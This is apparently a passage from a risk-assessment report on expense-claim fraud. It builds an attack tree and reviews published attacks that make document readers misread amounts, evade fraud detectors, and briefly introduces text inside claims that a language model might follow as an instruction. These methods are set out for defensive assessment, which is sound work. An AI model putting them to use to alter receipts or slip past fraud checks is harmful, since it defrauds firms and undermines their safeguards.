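To score attacks on models, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts to compare attributes in pairs, for example which of two kinds of access is harder to get. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated access to the deployed model file as hardest to get and data similar to the training data as easy to get. Black-box attacks that need only the model's decisions scored among the most severe. Attacks that poison the training data scored low because the attacker must first be able to change those data.

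Bitton and colleagues then worked through a small invented network with two routes to a wrong prediction:

- An attacker posing as a customer queries the model and makes an adversarial input. The chance of success is about 0.61 and the impact 0.33, so the risk is 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2.
- An attacker breaks into a web server (0.71), uses it to get into the database with the training data (0.61), and poisons the model (0.35). The impact is 0.66, so the risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.1.

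They conclude that the firm should deal with the adversarial input first, even though poisoning would do more damage. However, the worked example gives an attack with low performance a chance of 0.35, while the published formula gives it 0.71. The formula probably contains a mistake carried over from the one for ordinary vulnerabilities, where low complexity does mean a high chance of success. Using the formula as printed would reverse the ranking, with a risk of 0.203 for poisoning and 0.201 for the adversarial input.

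Bitton and colleagues' second route combines a break-in with an attack on a model. At the example firm, though, an intruder with that much access might have no reason to poison the model. If she could change the payment records directly, she would get her money sooner and with less effort.

### Taking success rates from published research

A firm that can't run its own experiments might borrow results from the literature. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes an automated system that does this. Someone who knows the system being assessed fills in a questionnaire about the model, its safeguards and one particular kind of attacker. FRAME estimates how feasible each attack is by multiplying the answers that matter for it, so a single impossible requirement rules the attack out. It then combines feasibility and impact with success rates for similar attacks on similar models to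 score each attack from 0 to 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including one that ranks customer reviews for an online shop. For an attacker posing as a buyer, FRAME gave a score of 5.98 to submitting variations of a review until one ranked highly, and 5.59 to preparing reviews on a substitute model. The next attack, slowing the system down, scored 2.85. Three experts rated the results' accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average across the six systems. But they were judging rankings they had already seen, so this shows that the rankings are plausible but not that they predict real attacks.

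The questionnaire doesn't ask about the number of queries, though the experts wanted it to, since monitoring may expose an attack that needs many. This omission is serious for expense claims because queries are the main burden on the attacker in a black-box attack.

FRAME's adjustment also seems to overstate the effect of defences. To account for adversarial retraining, Shapira and colleagues multiplied the old score of 5.98 by the attack's new success rate of 0.3 and got 1.8. But the old score already included a success rate, which the new rate should have replaced. If the old rate was 0.8, the score should fall to about 2.2.

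Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract success rates from papers, then checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. A reviewer can correct a wrong success rate by looking it up in the paper, but would have nothing to look up if a language model drafted the tree and left out a branch. It's therefore safer to list the attack routes independently before reading the draft. FRAME covers only attacks on models, so it would not supply missing branches for forged receipts or stolen logins.

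### Catalogues of possible leaves

Public catalogues can help an analyst find missing branches. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains one called ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. Version 2026.07 (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) sorts techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting access to a model or stealing passwords. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including JPMorganChase and Microsoft contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

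ATLAS splits the machine-only route into two entries. *Craft Adversarial Data* covers making the altered input, and MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* covers using that input, or a deepfake, to get past a model. This division is close to Yamaguchi and Aoki's, and in a tree the two entries would usually sit under an AND node.

Each ATLAS technique also has a maturity rating. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting, and the higher levels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The rating shows how strong the evidence for a technique is, but it isn't a probability. A technique that criminals have used can still be rare, and an easy one may have appeared only in research so far.

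MITRE published the Fight Fraud Framework, or F3, in April 2026. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists seven tactics, five of which have counterparts in MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks. The other two are specific to fraud, according to *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026). Positioning covers preparations made after gaining access, such as changing account settings, and monetization covers turning stolen assets into usable money. A forged receipt would fit under "Fake Documents", a sub-technique of "Create Fake Materials". *FIST* (2025), an open-source framework for fraud incidents, takes a similar approach.

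F3 covers some of the example firm's routes better than others. Its first release concentrates on fraud against banks and includes only incidents that involve a digital technique, such as phishing or unauthorised access, so it excludes purely paper-based fraud. It may therefore not cover an employee who submits the same genuine receipt twice through the expense app. CTID, the MITRE centre that developed F3, plans to extend it to more sectors and add defences.

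Neither catalogue gives costs or probabilities, or shows which techniques an attacker has to combine. A fraud against a Chinese tax platform depended on such a combination. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a criminal group bought personal information and high-definition photographs on an online black market and used them to get past a face check. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which retells the case from ATLAS, adds that the group fed a generated video to the system through a virtual camera app, then used the access to send invoices. The fake invoices totalled $76.2 million. In a tree, buying the data, fooling the model and issuing the invoices would be three children of one AND node, and blocking any of them would have stopped this route.

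### The example firm's full tree

There appears to be no published attack tree for a process that approves documents, so this tree combines parts from the work above. It has the four basic routes and a fifth, in which the cheat alters a duplicate so that the firm doesn't recognise it.

- Get an unjustified payment (OR)
  - Visible forgery (AND)
    - Produce a receipt with a false amount
    - Pass the remaining checks
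  - Adversarial input (AND)
    - Make an image that the model misreads (OR)
      - Use a copy of the firm's model
      - Use a substitute model
      - Use the outcomes of test claims
    - Get the alteration through the image clean-up intact
    - Pass the remaining checks
  - Duplicate (AND)
    - Obtain a genuine receipt that the firm has already paid
    - Submit it unaltered without the duplicate check catching it
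    - Pass the remaining checks
  - Altered duplicate (AND)
    - Obtain a genuine receipt that the firm has already paid
    - Alter it so that the duplicate check misses it (OR)
      - Change a detail that a person would also notice
      - Change only what the machine reads
    - Pass the remaining checks
  - System access (AND)
    - Obtain an approver's login
    - Change a payment record without anyone noticing

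The tree contains eight complete routes, because there are three ways to make an adversarial input and two ways to alter a duplicate. The altered duplicate needs its own branch because it can succeed where the simpler routes fail. An unaltered duplicate fails if the firm recognises it, and a forged amount may look suspicious. An altered duplicate can keep the real merchant and a plausible amount, since the cheat only needs the firm to treat an old dinner as a new one. A better duplicate check makes the unaltered duplicate less attractive, but the altered one may still work, so a tree with only the four basic routes could make the check look more effective than it is.

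"Pass the remaining checks" appears in four branches, but each needs its own probability. A receipt altered from 84 to 384 euros is more likely to get a high fraud score than a genuine one. The chance of passing may also fall after a failed attempt, because a rejected claim becomes part of the claimant's history. Multiplying the failure chances of several attempts as if they were independent would then overstate the cheat's chance of getting at least one claim paid.

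Some leaves are easier to measure together. If the firm runs altered test images through the whole process, including the clean-up, it gets a single success rate that covers both the alteration and its survival through the clean-up. It should count only misreadings that raise the amount, since a cheat gains nothing when the model reads 84 as 48. The firm has to estimate the login and changed-record leaves from past incidents and its staff's judgement.

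The tree still leaves out some ways to cheat. An employee could claim a private dinner as a business one, an approver could knowingly accept a forgery, and someone could try to influence the model that judges the claim instead of the one that reads it. An analyst would add these as further branches under the goal.

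## Can a document be altered so that only the machine misreads it?

Researchers have altered cheques, invoices and ordinary pages so that software misread them while people could still read them correctly. In most of these experiments, they had a copy of the model to practise on and gave it image files directly. An employee who wants the example firm to pay 384 euros for an 84-euro dinner has a harder task, because her alteration has to survive the expense app's image clean-up and work on a model she may know nothing about.

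### Why documents differ from photographs

If every pixel in a photograph gets slightly lighter or darker, the shifts can add up inside a model to a different answer. People don't notice them because fur, leaves and shadows already vary from one pixel to the next. Such changes are harder to hide on a receipt because it is mostly blank paper, where grey specks show.

Many text-recognition systems also binarise the image, turning every pixel either black or white before reading it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, with a cut-off at 128. If an attacker darkens a white pixel from 255 to 235, the software turns it back to pure white, so the change has no effect.

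The attacker also needs a particular wrong answer. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader that processes a whole line at a time. Careless damage to a line usually makes such a reader reject it or output gibberish. Song and Shmatikov therefore chose the wrong text in advance and searched for an altered image that solved

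minimise *c* · *L*(*x*′, *t*) + ‖*x* − *x*′‖²

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ is the altered one, and *t* is the text the attacker wants the model to output. *L* measures how far the model's output is from *t*, the second term measures how much the image has changed, and *c* sets the relative weight of the two.

This was a white-box attack, meaning the researchers had Tesseract's full parameters. They tried it on 120 words that look similar to their opposites, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 fonts. In 14 of the fonts, Tesseract output the opposite for at least 90% of the words. They also got it to read "Tuesday, May 19" in an image of an email as "Thursday, May 21", changing the weekday so that it matched the new date. Someone altering a receipt would similarly have to keep the items consistent with the total if the firm checks that they add up.

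These alterations consisted of faint shades. OCRopus, another text reader, binarises its input, and that step destroyed almost the entire alteration.

### The cheque study

Binarisation turned out to be weak protection. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, showed that an attacker can do without faint shades by switching a few pixels completely from black to white or back. If *F*(*x*) is the model's confidence that an image shows its true text, the attacker wants to

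minimise *F*(*x*′), where *x*′ differs from *x* in at most *k* pixels

The attack may flip only a limited number of pixels, set at a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. Trying every combination is impossible, since there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to flip ten pixels in an image of 50,000. The simplest method repeatedly flips whichever single pixel lowers the model's confidence most, until the model gives a wrong answer. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it fooled a neural network in 80% of cases with seven flips or fewer.

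That method leaves visible specks on blank paper and needs a large number of queries. An improved version, SCAR, flips pixels only where black meets white, so the edge of a pen stroke becomes slightly rougher. It needs more flips, but they are much harder to notice. SCAR also reduces the number of queries by first trying pixels close to the last one it flipped and pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

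Balkanski and colleagues ran their attacks on 100 printed four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract output a different English word. With SCAR, Tesseract read "cape" as "tape" and "full" as "fall". The choice of pixel matters, since most single-pixel flips in the word "idle" made Tesseract more confident in the correct answer.

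Cheques are harder because they state the amount twice. One model reads the figures and another reads the words, and the software flags the cheque if the two disagree or if either has low confidence. The attacker therefore has to find a wrong amount *t* and an altered image that

maximise *F*figures(*x*′, *t*) + *F*words(*x*′, *t*), where both models rank *t* first

Choosing *t* is difficult because the cheque software listed only each model's few most likely amounts, and on an unaltered cheque the two lists might have no wrong amount in common. Balkanski and colleagues first altered the image to reduce both models' confidence in the true amount. For each wrong amount, they then took the lower of the two models' confidences, and they chose the amount for which this value was highest. Suppose the model for figures gives 901 a confidence of 0.4 and 701 a confidence of 0.3, while the model for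 words gives them 0.05 and 0.25. The lower values are 0.05 for 901 and 0.25 for 701, so the attack would aim for 701.

They tested this on suppliers' software that major US banks used for cheques customers deposit by phone. It worked on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In about three quarters of these successes, both models assigned the wrong amount a confidence of at least 50%. These high-confidence successes took an average of about 12 flipped pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. One cheque for $401 was read as $701, with a confidence of at least 80% from both models.

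Other examples were $562 read as $862 and $2 read as $3. All of these are increases, but the method does not favour higher amounts. It targets whichever wrong amount both models rate as most plausible. An attacker who required a large increase would probably succeed less often.

The high-confidence successes needed an average of 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words. If each query were a failed claim at the example firm, one altered document would cost more than two million euros. Balkanski and colleagues could make so many queries because they had licensed the software. They paid for each query, but no bank saw their attempts, and they could see the software's confidence scores. This counts as a black-box attack because they didn't know the models' internals, but they had far better access than a bank customer or an employee with an expense app.

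Private access also lets an attacker submit only the altered cheques that work, so her chance of success would be far higher than 17.1%. The study therefore belongs under "Use a copy of the firm's model" in the example firm's tree, even though the attackers never saw the model's internal workings.

### Models that read the page in one step

Many newer systems that skip separate text recognition take a page image and a question, such as "What is the total?", and return an answer. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (*Counterfeit Answers*, 2025) attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 samples from a collection of real invoices.

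Pintore and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the model, including how it resizes the page and the exact question it will be asked. An attacker could plausibly know the question, because a company that processes invoices automatically may ask the same ones every time. The researchers rebuilt each model's image preparation to calculate how every pixel affected the answer. They then saved the altered pages as files and tested them on unmodified copies of the public models.

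In one version of the attack, the attacker could change the whole page, but each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels for Pix2Struct and 32 for Donut. This made the model give the attacker's chosen answer in nearly 100% of cases on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. In another version, the attacker could change only a small square in the bottom-right corner, which could pass for a stamp or logo, by up to 96 levels. This worked almost every time on Pix2Struct, but in fewer than 20% of cases on Donut.

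The attack succeeded less often when it had to force several answers at once, and on Donut its success rate was close to zero with just two. A cheat may need to change only one answer, because the merchant and date on her receipt can stay as they are, and attacks on a single answer left most of the others unchanged. But if the firm also reads the tax and the items and checks that they add up, she has to change several answers consistently, and the much lower success rates apply.

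The forced answers were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Try later". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including amounts of money, but they didn't test amounts. At the example firm, "No Answer" in the total field would fail the format check, and the claim would go to a person. The models were also inaccurate before any attack, scoring 51% and 41% on these invoices on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. No sensible firm would let them approve payments alone.

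Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, tested stronger models from 2024 and 2025 that can describe images and answer questions about them, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. They repeated the word "confidential" diagonally across each page in pale letters that covered about 8% of it. They then adjusted the shades inside those letters until the model's internal representation of the page no longer resembled that of the clean page.

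The attack made Qwen2.5-VL give wrong answers to 96.8% of the questions it had answered correctly on clean pages, and InternVL2.5 to 71.9%. The same watermark without the adjustments caused wrong answers to only 4.0% and 8.9%, and random noise inside the letters had about as little effect. Fifteen volunteers looked at samples and judged the original text fully readable in about 98% of cases, almost the same as with the ordinary watermark.

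The watermark could work without covering much of the text. When Han and colleagues placed it mainly on blank parts of the page, the attack spoiled 99% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers but only 22% of InternVL2.5's. A supplier could put a watermark on an invoice without arousing suspicion, though one would look odd on a restaurant receipt.

This attack would be more useful to a saboteur than to a fraudster, because the attacker can't choose what wrong answer the model gives. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the page said 26,761. A firm that checks whether amounts are plausible would stop a payment like that. Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which first works out the layout of a page and then reads each part. Its average text error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 under attack. In a follow-up on 200 pages, they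 gave the model the correct layout but left the altered pixels in place, and the error was only 0.07, so it could still read the altered text when it had the right layout. Without that layout, it had found no layout at all on 37 of the 200 pages, a failure that a firm's software could easily detect.

### Wrong categories and wrong fields

Some systems sort incoming pages by type before reading them. Fronteau and colleagues attacked this sorting step. A cheat gains little from fooling it unless the firm checks some types of document less strictly than others, so their results are more useful as evidence of how attacks and defences behave on documents. The images from their black-box attack looked blurry and darker than real pages, because the method adds noise without accounting for how bright documents normally are. A person who saw one might well be suspicious.

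Adversarial training worked unusually well in tests by Fronteau and colleagues. It reduced accuracy on clean pages by less than two percentage points, and the trained models still sorted 82% to 88% of pages correctly under white-box attacks that had cut some undefended models' accuracy to zero. The researchers suggest that it is far more effective on documents than on ordinary images. However, the training and the attacks both used small changes to pixels, and the researchers didn't test larger changes such as a different font or bold type.

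A model can also misread a document when nobody has calculated an attack. Xue and colleagues made simple changes to forms and measured the effect on a model that finds fields such as the date, company and total. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Change | Invoices | Receipts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| Words put in random order | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Fields moved to other places | 58.8 | 49.7 |
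| Values replaced by others of the same kind | 54.5 | 74.4 |

The three changes together reduced the score for invoices to 25.7. Receipts normally have the company's name and address at the top, and the model relied on this. When Xue and colleagues moved both to the bottom, the score for addresses fell to 1.7.

A supplier designs its own invoices, so it can easily cause errors by using an unusual layout. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a person who inspects the invoice finds nothing false on it. The supplier can't easily control which error occurs, though. The test closest to a useful attack scattered extra dates, numbers and sums of money over the page, which lowered the share of extracted values that were correct from 70.9% to 66.2%. Xue and colleagues also kept the true totals when they replaced other values, so the bottom row of the table is little evidence about misread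 amounts.

The figures probably overstate the problem for a current system. Xue and colleagues trained their model on only 158 invoices or 237 receipts, and a model with more varied training data should depend less on one layout. They also changed the words and positions after text recognition, so a supplier would have to find a printed design with the same effect, and no ordinary design puts all the words in random order.

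### Printing, compression and resizing

An alteration has to reach the model more or less intact. Printing a document and scanning it again is the hardest test, but Song and Shmatikov passed it with a printed image of "superiority" that Tesseract read as "inferiority". The alteration had to be about five times as large as in their purely digital examples. An attack with such a large alteration usually fails, because Tesseract rejects noisy images, and it rejected more of them as the alterations grew.

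A claimant can skip printing the altered document if the app accepts existing image files. If it accepts only live photographs, she would have to replace the camera's picture with her own file. Balkanski and colleagues, who didn't print their altered cheques, describe this as easy on Android phones. The group that defrauded the Chinese tax platform got past a face check in a similar way.

Even a file that is never printed or scanned is usually compressed. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, which may include the alteration. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of compression on four black-box attacks that made a model mistake cats for dogs. They also trained software to detect the altered images and asked 127 people how visible the changes were.

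| Attack | Survived JPEG almost unweakened | Detector's score | Rated invisible or slightly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

A detector score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People found SimBA-DCT's changes hardest to see, but almost none of its images kept their full strength after compression. ECLIPSE, which Panebianco and colleagues designed, has the best balance. JPEG compression weakened most of its images, but for 89% of them the model's confidence in the wrong answer fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, each returning the model's confidence score.

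These were photographs of animals, so the results may not carry over to receipts. A plain background probably makes the changes easier to see. Flipped pixels on the edges of letters might survive compression better than faint noise, since each one is a large change, but Panebianco and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

Compression isn't a dependable defence for documents either. In tests by Fronteau and colleagues, compressing each page before classification raised one model's accuracy under a black-box attack from 2.5% to 79.1%, but it lowered the same model's accuracy under transfer attacks from about 84% to about 73%. Compression also lowered its accuracy on clean pages by 4 points, which explains only part of the drop under transfer attacks.

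Resizing had a stronger effect in some cases. Han and colleagues limited the longer side of each page to between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels, as an app might do to save storage. The attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.6% to between 17% and 25%. When they prepared the watermark for several sizes, it succeeded in 23% to 41% of cases. Resizing protected InternVL2.5 much less, and the original attack still succeeded in 49% to 67% of cases. A firm therefore can't assume that its own clean-up protects it.

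### When the attacker doesn't have the model

A cheat who doesn't have a copy of the firm's model can prepare the image on a substitute, but Song and Shmatikov found that their images didn't work on other text-recognition programs, including an older version of Tesseract. Even within Tesseract, an altered word stopped working when they moved it to another document, because the model reads each word in the context of its line. A cheat would therefore have to prepare every receipt separately.

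Han and colleagues found that the result depends on how closely the two models are related:

| Prepared on | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Altered watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | A smaller version of it | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| InternVL2.5 | A smaller version of it | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA with Mistral | LLaVA with Vicuna | 24.2% | 66.3% |

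The last row compares two versions of a model called LLaVA, which process images with the same type of component but use different language models. When transferred between unrelated models, the altered watermark did little more damage than an ordinary one. A firm that builds on a published model may therefore be at greater risk than it would seem, even if it keeps the details secret, because an attacker who guesses the model's family can practise on a related model. The tests didn't include models that a company had adapted to its own documents.

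### The adversarial branch at the example firm

These results allow a rough check on the three ways of making an adversarial input in the firm's tree. The calculation again uses a 400-euro gain, a 200-euro loss on failure, and an assumed 0.8 chance that a claim passes the other checks.

A cheat who tests her images on a copy of the whole process, including the clean-up, has a chance of success close to 0.8. Her expected profit is 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 200 = 280 euros per claim, before the cost of getting the copy. If the copy cost 5,000 euros, she would need 18 claims to recover the money. Preparing an image would take much less effort than getting the copy. Han and colleagues needed an average of about 17 minutes of computing per page for Qwen2.5-VL.

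If she has the model but not the clean-up settings, she can't tell which images will survive the clean-up. With a survival rate of 0.25, roughly the best result for the original attack on resized pages with Qwen2.5-VL, her chance of success falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and she loses 80 euros per claim on average. Keeping the settings secret could therefore help the firm, at least until she learns to prepare images for several sizes.

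A substitute model from an unrelated family gives her a chance of at most 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.1, far below the one in three she needs to break even. With a close relative, the best rate in the table gives 0.66 × 0.8 = 0.53, which is above break-even, but the 66% includes every kind of wrong answer. To break even, she would need nearly two thirds of the wrong answers to be higher amounts within the 400-euro limit, which is unlikely when she can't choose the answer. An attack aimed at a particular amount might do better or worse, and none of these experiments measured how well such an attack transfers between current models.

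It would be impractical for a fraudster to build an adversarial image from scratch by submitting test claims, because the attacks on cheques and photographs needed thousands of queries, even with a confidence score after each one.

A failed attempt by this route may cost the cheat less than the assumed 200 euros. *Spartan Networks* (Menet, Gagnon and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical attack on a cheque reader in which a caught attacker can blame the system, since anyone who looks at the cheque sees the true amount. If a failed attempt cost the cheat only 50 euros, she would break even with one success in nine. With a closely related substitute, about a fifth of the wrong answers would then have to be useful to her. The excuse would become less believable after several claims, and an investigator who found the same strange noise on each image would have evidence of intent.

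The receipt can also expose her after the firm has paid, because the stored image still shows 84 euros next to a payment of 384. An auditor who compares the two will find the error without any knowledge of machine learning. A forged receipt for 384 euros would match the payment, so this comparison would not reveal the fraud.

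## Can the model that judges a claim be steered?

Once the software has read a receipt, a fraud model scores the claim, and at some firms a language model then decides what happens to it. A claimant can try to influence the fraud model by changing facts it uses, such as the amount or the date. She can also add text to the document that the language model may follow as an instruction. Either method can work even if the software reads every word correctly.

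### Why cost matters more than visibility

Fraud models mostly work on tabular data, with one row per claim or payment and columns such as amount, time, merchant and device. Attacks on images usually limit how far each pixel may change, so that people won't notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that such a limit means little for tabular data. Nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201 is perceptible, or how far an Android phone is from an iPhone. Visibility may not matter to the attacker anyway, since a fraudster gains more by getting $2,000 past the detector than $200, however large the change.

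They limit the attack by money instead:

profit = gain − cost of the changes

Some attackers have a fixed budget for changes, while others will pay for any change that leaves enough profit. Suppose a $300 change gets a payment past the detector. An attacker with a $100 budget can't afford it. But an attacker who wants a profit of at least $50 would pay for it on a $2,000 payment, though not on a $200 one. A defender who assumes a fixed $100 budget would overlook the attack on the $2,000 payment.

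Kireev and colleagues' search for an attack starts from a transaction that the detector flags. It tries each change the attacker could make, picks the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar, and repeats this until the detector passes the transaction or the money runs out. They tested it on a public collection of about 600,000 online payments, where the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. Almost every attempt against one neural network succeeded, with an average profit of $125 based on assumed prices for the changes. But the attacker could query the model's score for free, which no claimant at the example firm can do.

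The cheapest change to an expense claim may be to ask for less. The forged receipt for 400 euros in the firm's first calculation had a 0.5 chance of success and an expected profit of 90 euros. If a forged receipt for 300 euros looked ordinary enough to have a 0.8 chance, the expected profit would be 0.8 × 300 − 10 − 0.2 × 200 = 190 euros. Asking for 100 euros less pays off whenever it raises the chance of success above 0.6. A fraud model can thus reduce what a cheat takes per claim even when it fails to flag her.

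### Getting past a bank's detector

In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) studied thieves who can't query the detector. The thief has taken over a customer's online account and wants to transfer money out, but can freely choose only the amount and the time. The detector relies heavily on totals, counts and averages over the past hour, day or month, which also depend on what the customer did earlier.

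The thief trains a substitute detector on an old set of bank transactions. He uses a month of the victim's history to calculate how a new payment would change the totals and averages, tests possible payments on the substitute, and sends only those it does not flag.

The table gives results for a thief who knew nothing about the bank's detector and planned 20 payments of €2,500 per victim. The column for ordinary frauds comes from a separate test that used frauds nobody had adapted to the detector.

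| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Adapted frauds missed | Victims with at least one payment flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80% | 69% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 95% | 6% |

Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, and the active-learning model learns from analysts' feedback. Banksealer was the system in use at the bank that supplied the data. It also missed most ordinary frauds, partly because the researchers had to keep the bank's settings, so the 95% of adapted frauds it missed is weak evidence about the attack. The random forest gives better evidence, because it missed 4% of the frauds before they were adapted and 63% afterward.

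Even so, the random forest would probably have caught the thief, since it flagged at least one payment for 93% of victims. With five payments of €15,000, the figure fell to 68% because the detector had fewer chances. Carminati and colleagues consider the risk of detection and the difficulty of getting bank data serious obstacles to using the attack.

Knowing which totals and averages the detector used, or having its training data, helped the thief surprisingly little. He avoided the detector every time when he had complete knowledge of it. All the frauds were synthetic and both sets of transactions came from one bank, so a substitute trained on another bank's customers might work less well.

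An undetected fraud can also make later ones easier. If the bank retrains its detector on payments it accepted, the detector learns to treat similar frauds as normal. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated thieves who exploited this by adapting their payments over time. When the thieves had limited or no knowledge of the detector, it caught 55% to 91% of the attacks. But some attacks ran for a couple of months before it caught them, and the average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the setting.

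### A test on a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested a model built on public data and a system in commercial use. The public data were 1,000 German loan applications, with the rejected ones standing in for fraud. The researchers took three attacks designed for images and applied them to 82 applications that their model had correctly flagged.

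At first none of the three attacks worked, because they stopped as soon as the model's estimate of the risk fell below 50%, but the model rejected anything above 19.2%. When they used the model's actual cut-off, all three succeeded every time, though one produced unrealistic values in 87% of cases. The success rate stayed at 100% after the researchers corrected such values and barred changes to fields that an applicant can't edit, such as age.

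They also steered the attacks away from fields that an investigator would probably check, by treating changes to those fields as larger. In the attack where this helped most, changes to such fields fell from 592 to 214. One application needed only a different checking account status, which lowered the estimated risk from 27.5% to 12.7%.

Cartella and colleagues prepared 44 fraudulent transactions on a substitute model and tested them on a live system, whose purpose and all other details they kept confidential. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but it automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. With only 44 attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. At the example firm, a cheat who spent 10 euros on a forged receipt and had a 13.6% chance of getting 400 euros would lose about 128 euros per claim on average. A 27% chance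 would still be too low to break even.

### Why laboratory success rates are higher

In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) report a far higher success rate, 99%, against two fraud models. They trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish it from real data. Their attacker needed access only to the fraud model's outputs.

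The data were 1,000 public insurance records, which appear to cover motor insurance despite the paper's title, because they include fields such as "vehicle_claim" and "incident_severity". The network generated its records from random numbers, and Pang and Li don't describe checking whether those records could belong to real claims. A fraudster needs the model to accept a claim that she can support with documents and that pays her money. An artificial record that passes as legitimate may be impossible to document and may pay nothing, so the 99% is weak evidence of her chances.

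Attacks without such checks can produce nonsensical records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports one that put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical field. Less obvious errors can also make a case impossible, as in the example Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) give in *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders* of a loan file in which the credit check comes before the documents are verified. A firm's ordinary rules could reject such records before the fraud model scores them.

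How researchers handle impossible records can completely change the result. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same white-box attack under different limits and counted the valid records that changed the model's verdict, averaging the counts over three runs.

| Limit on the attack | Online payments | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 0 | 3.7 |
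| Repair records during the attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Repair them and change only fields the attacker controls | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack made both models look safe, because the attack was not designed to produce valid ones. When it was, the results depended on who controlled the fields that mattered most to each model. The loan model relied on fields that applicants fill in themselves, such as income and the purpose of the loan, while the payment model relied more on fields that only the institution can change.

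For an expense claim, the claimant supplies the amount, date, merchant and purpose, while the firm holds her past claims. The firm could score the claim without using anything she supplies, but the score would be less accurate. When Kireev and colleagues hid all the fields an attacker could change, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on online payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on home loans, where guessing would score about 50%.

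Outside the laboratory, attackers also struggle to get data for a substitute model. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which studies attacks on credit-card fraud detection, points out that attackers usually need transactions labelled as fraudulent or genuine. Frauds are rare, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of genuine payments. An attack that works on the substitute may also fail on the real model. In a side experiment, Carminati and colleagues changed the totals and averages directly, which a real customer can't do. The changes fooled the neural network they had used to design the attack 99.3% of the time, but fooled a random forest trained on the same data only 16.1% of the time.

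*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes further obstacles. A detector may use information that no outsider has, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular payment terminal. Banks keep updating their models, and each test risks a stolen card that the thief had to pay for. Even if the detector accepts a transaction, an investigator may block the card later. A thief with enough cards could overcome some of these problems by using each card only once, but an employee at the example firm has only one identity to test with.

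### Text that a language model follows

A language model can judge a claim by reading the documents and applying the firm's rules. It can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested language models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance claims and found that they were not yet consistently reliable. Good performance on individual judgements didn't reliably lead to the right overall decision. Each claim involved about 23 judgements on average. If a model got each one right 98% of the time, independently, it would get all 23 right in about 63% of claims.

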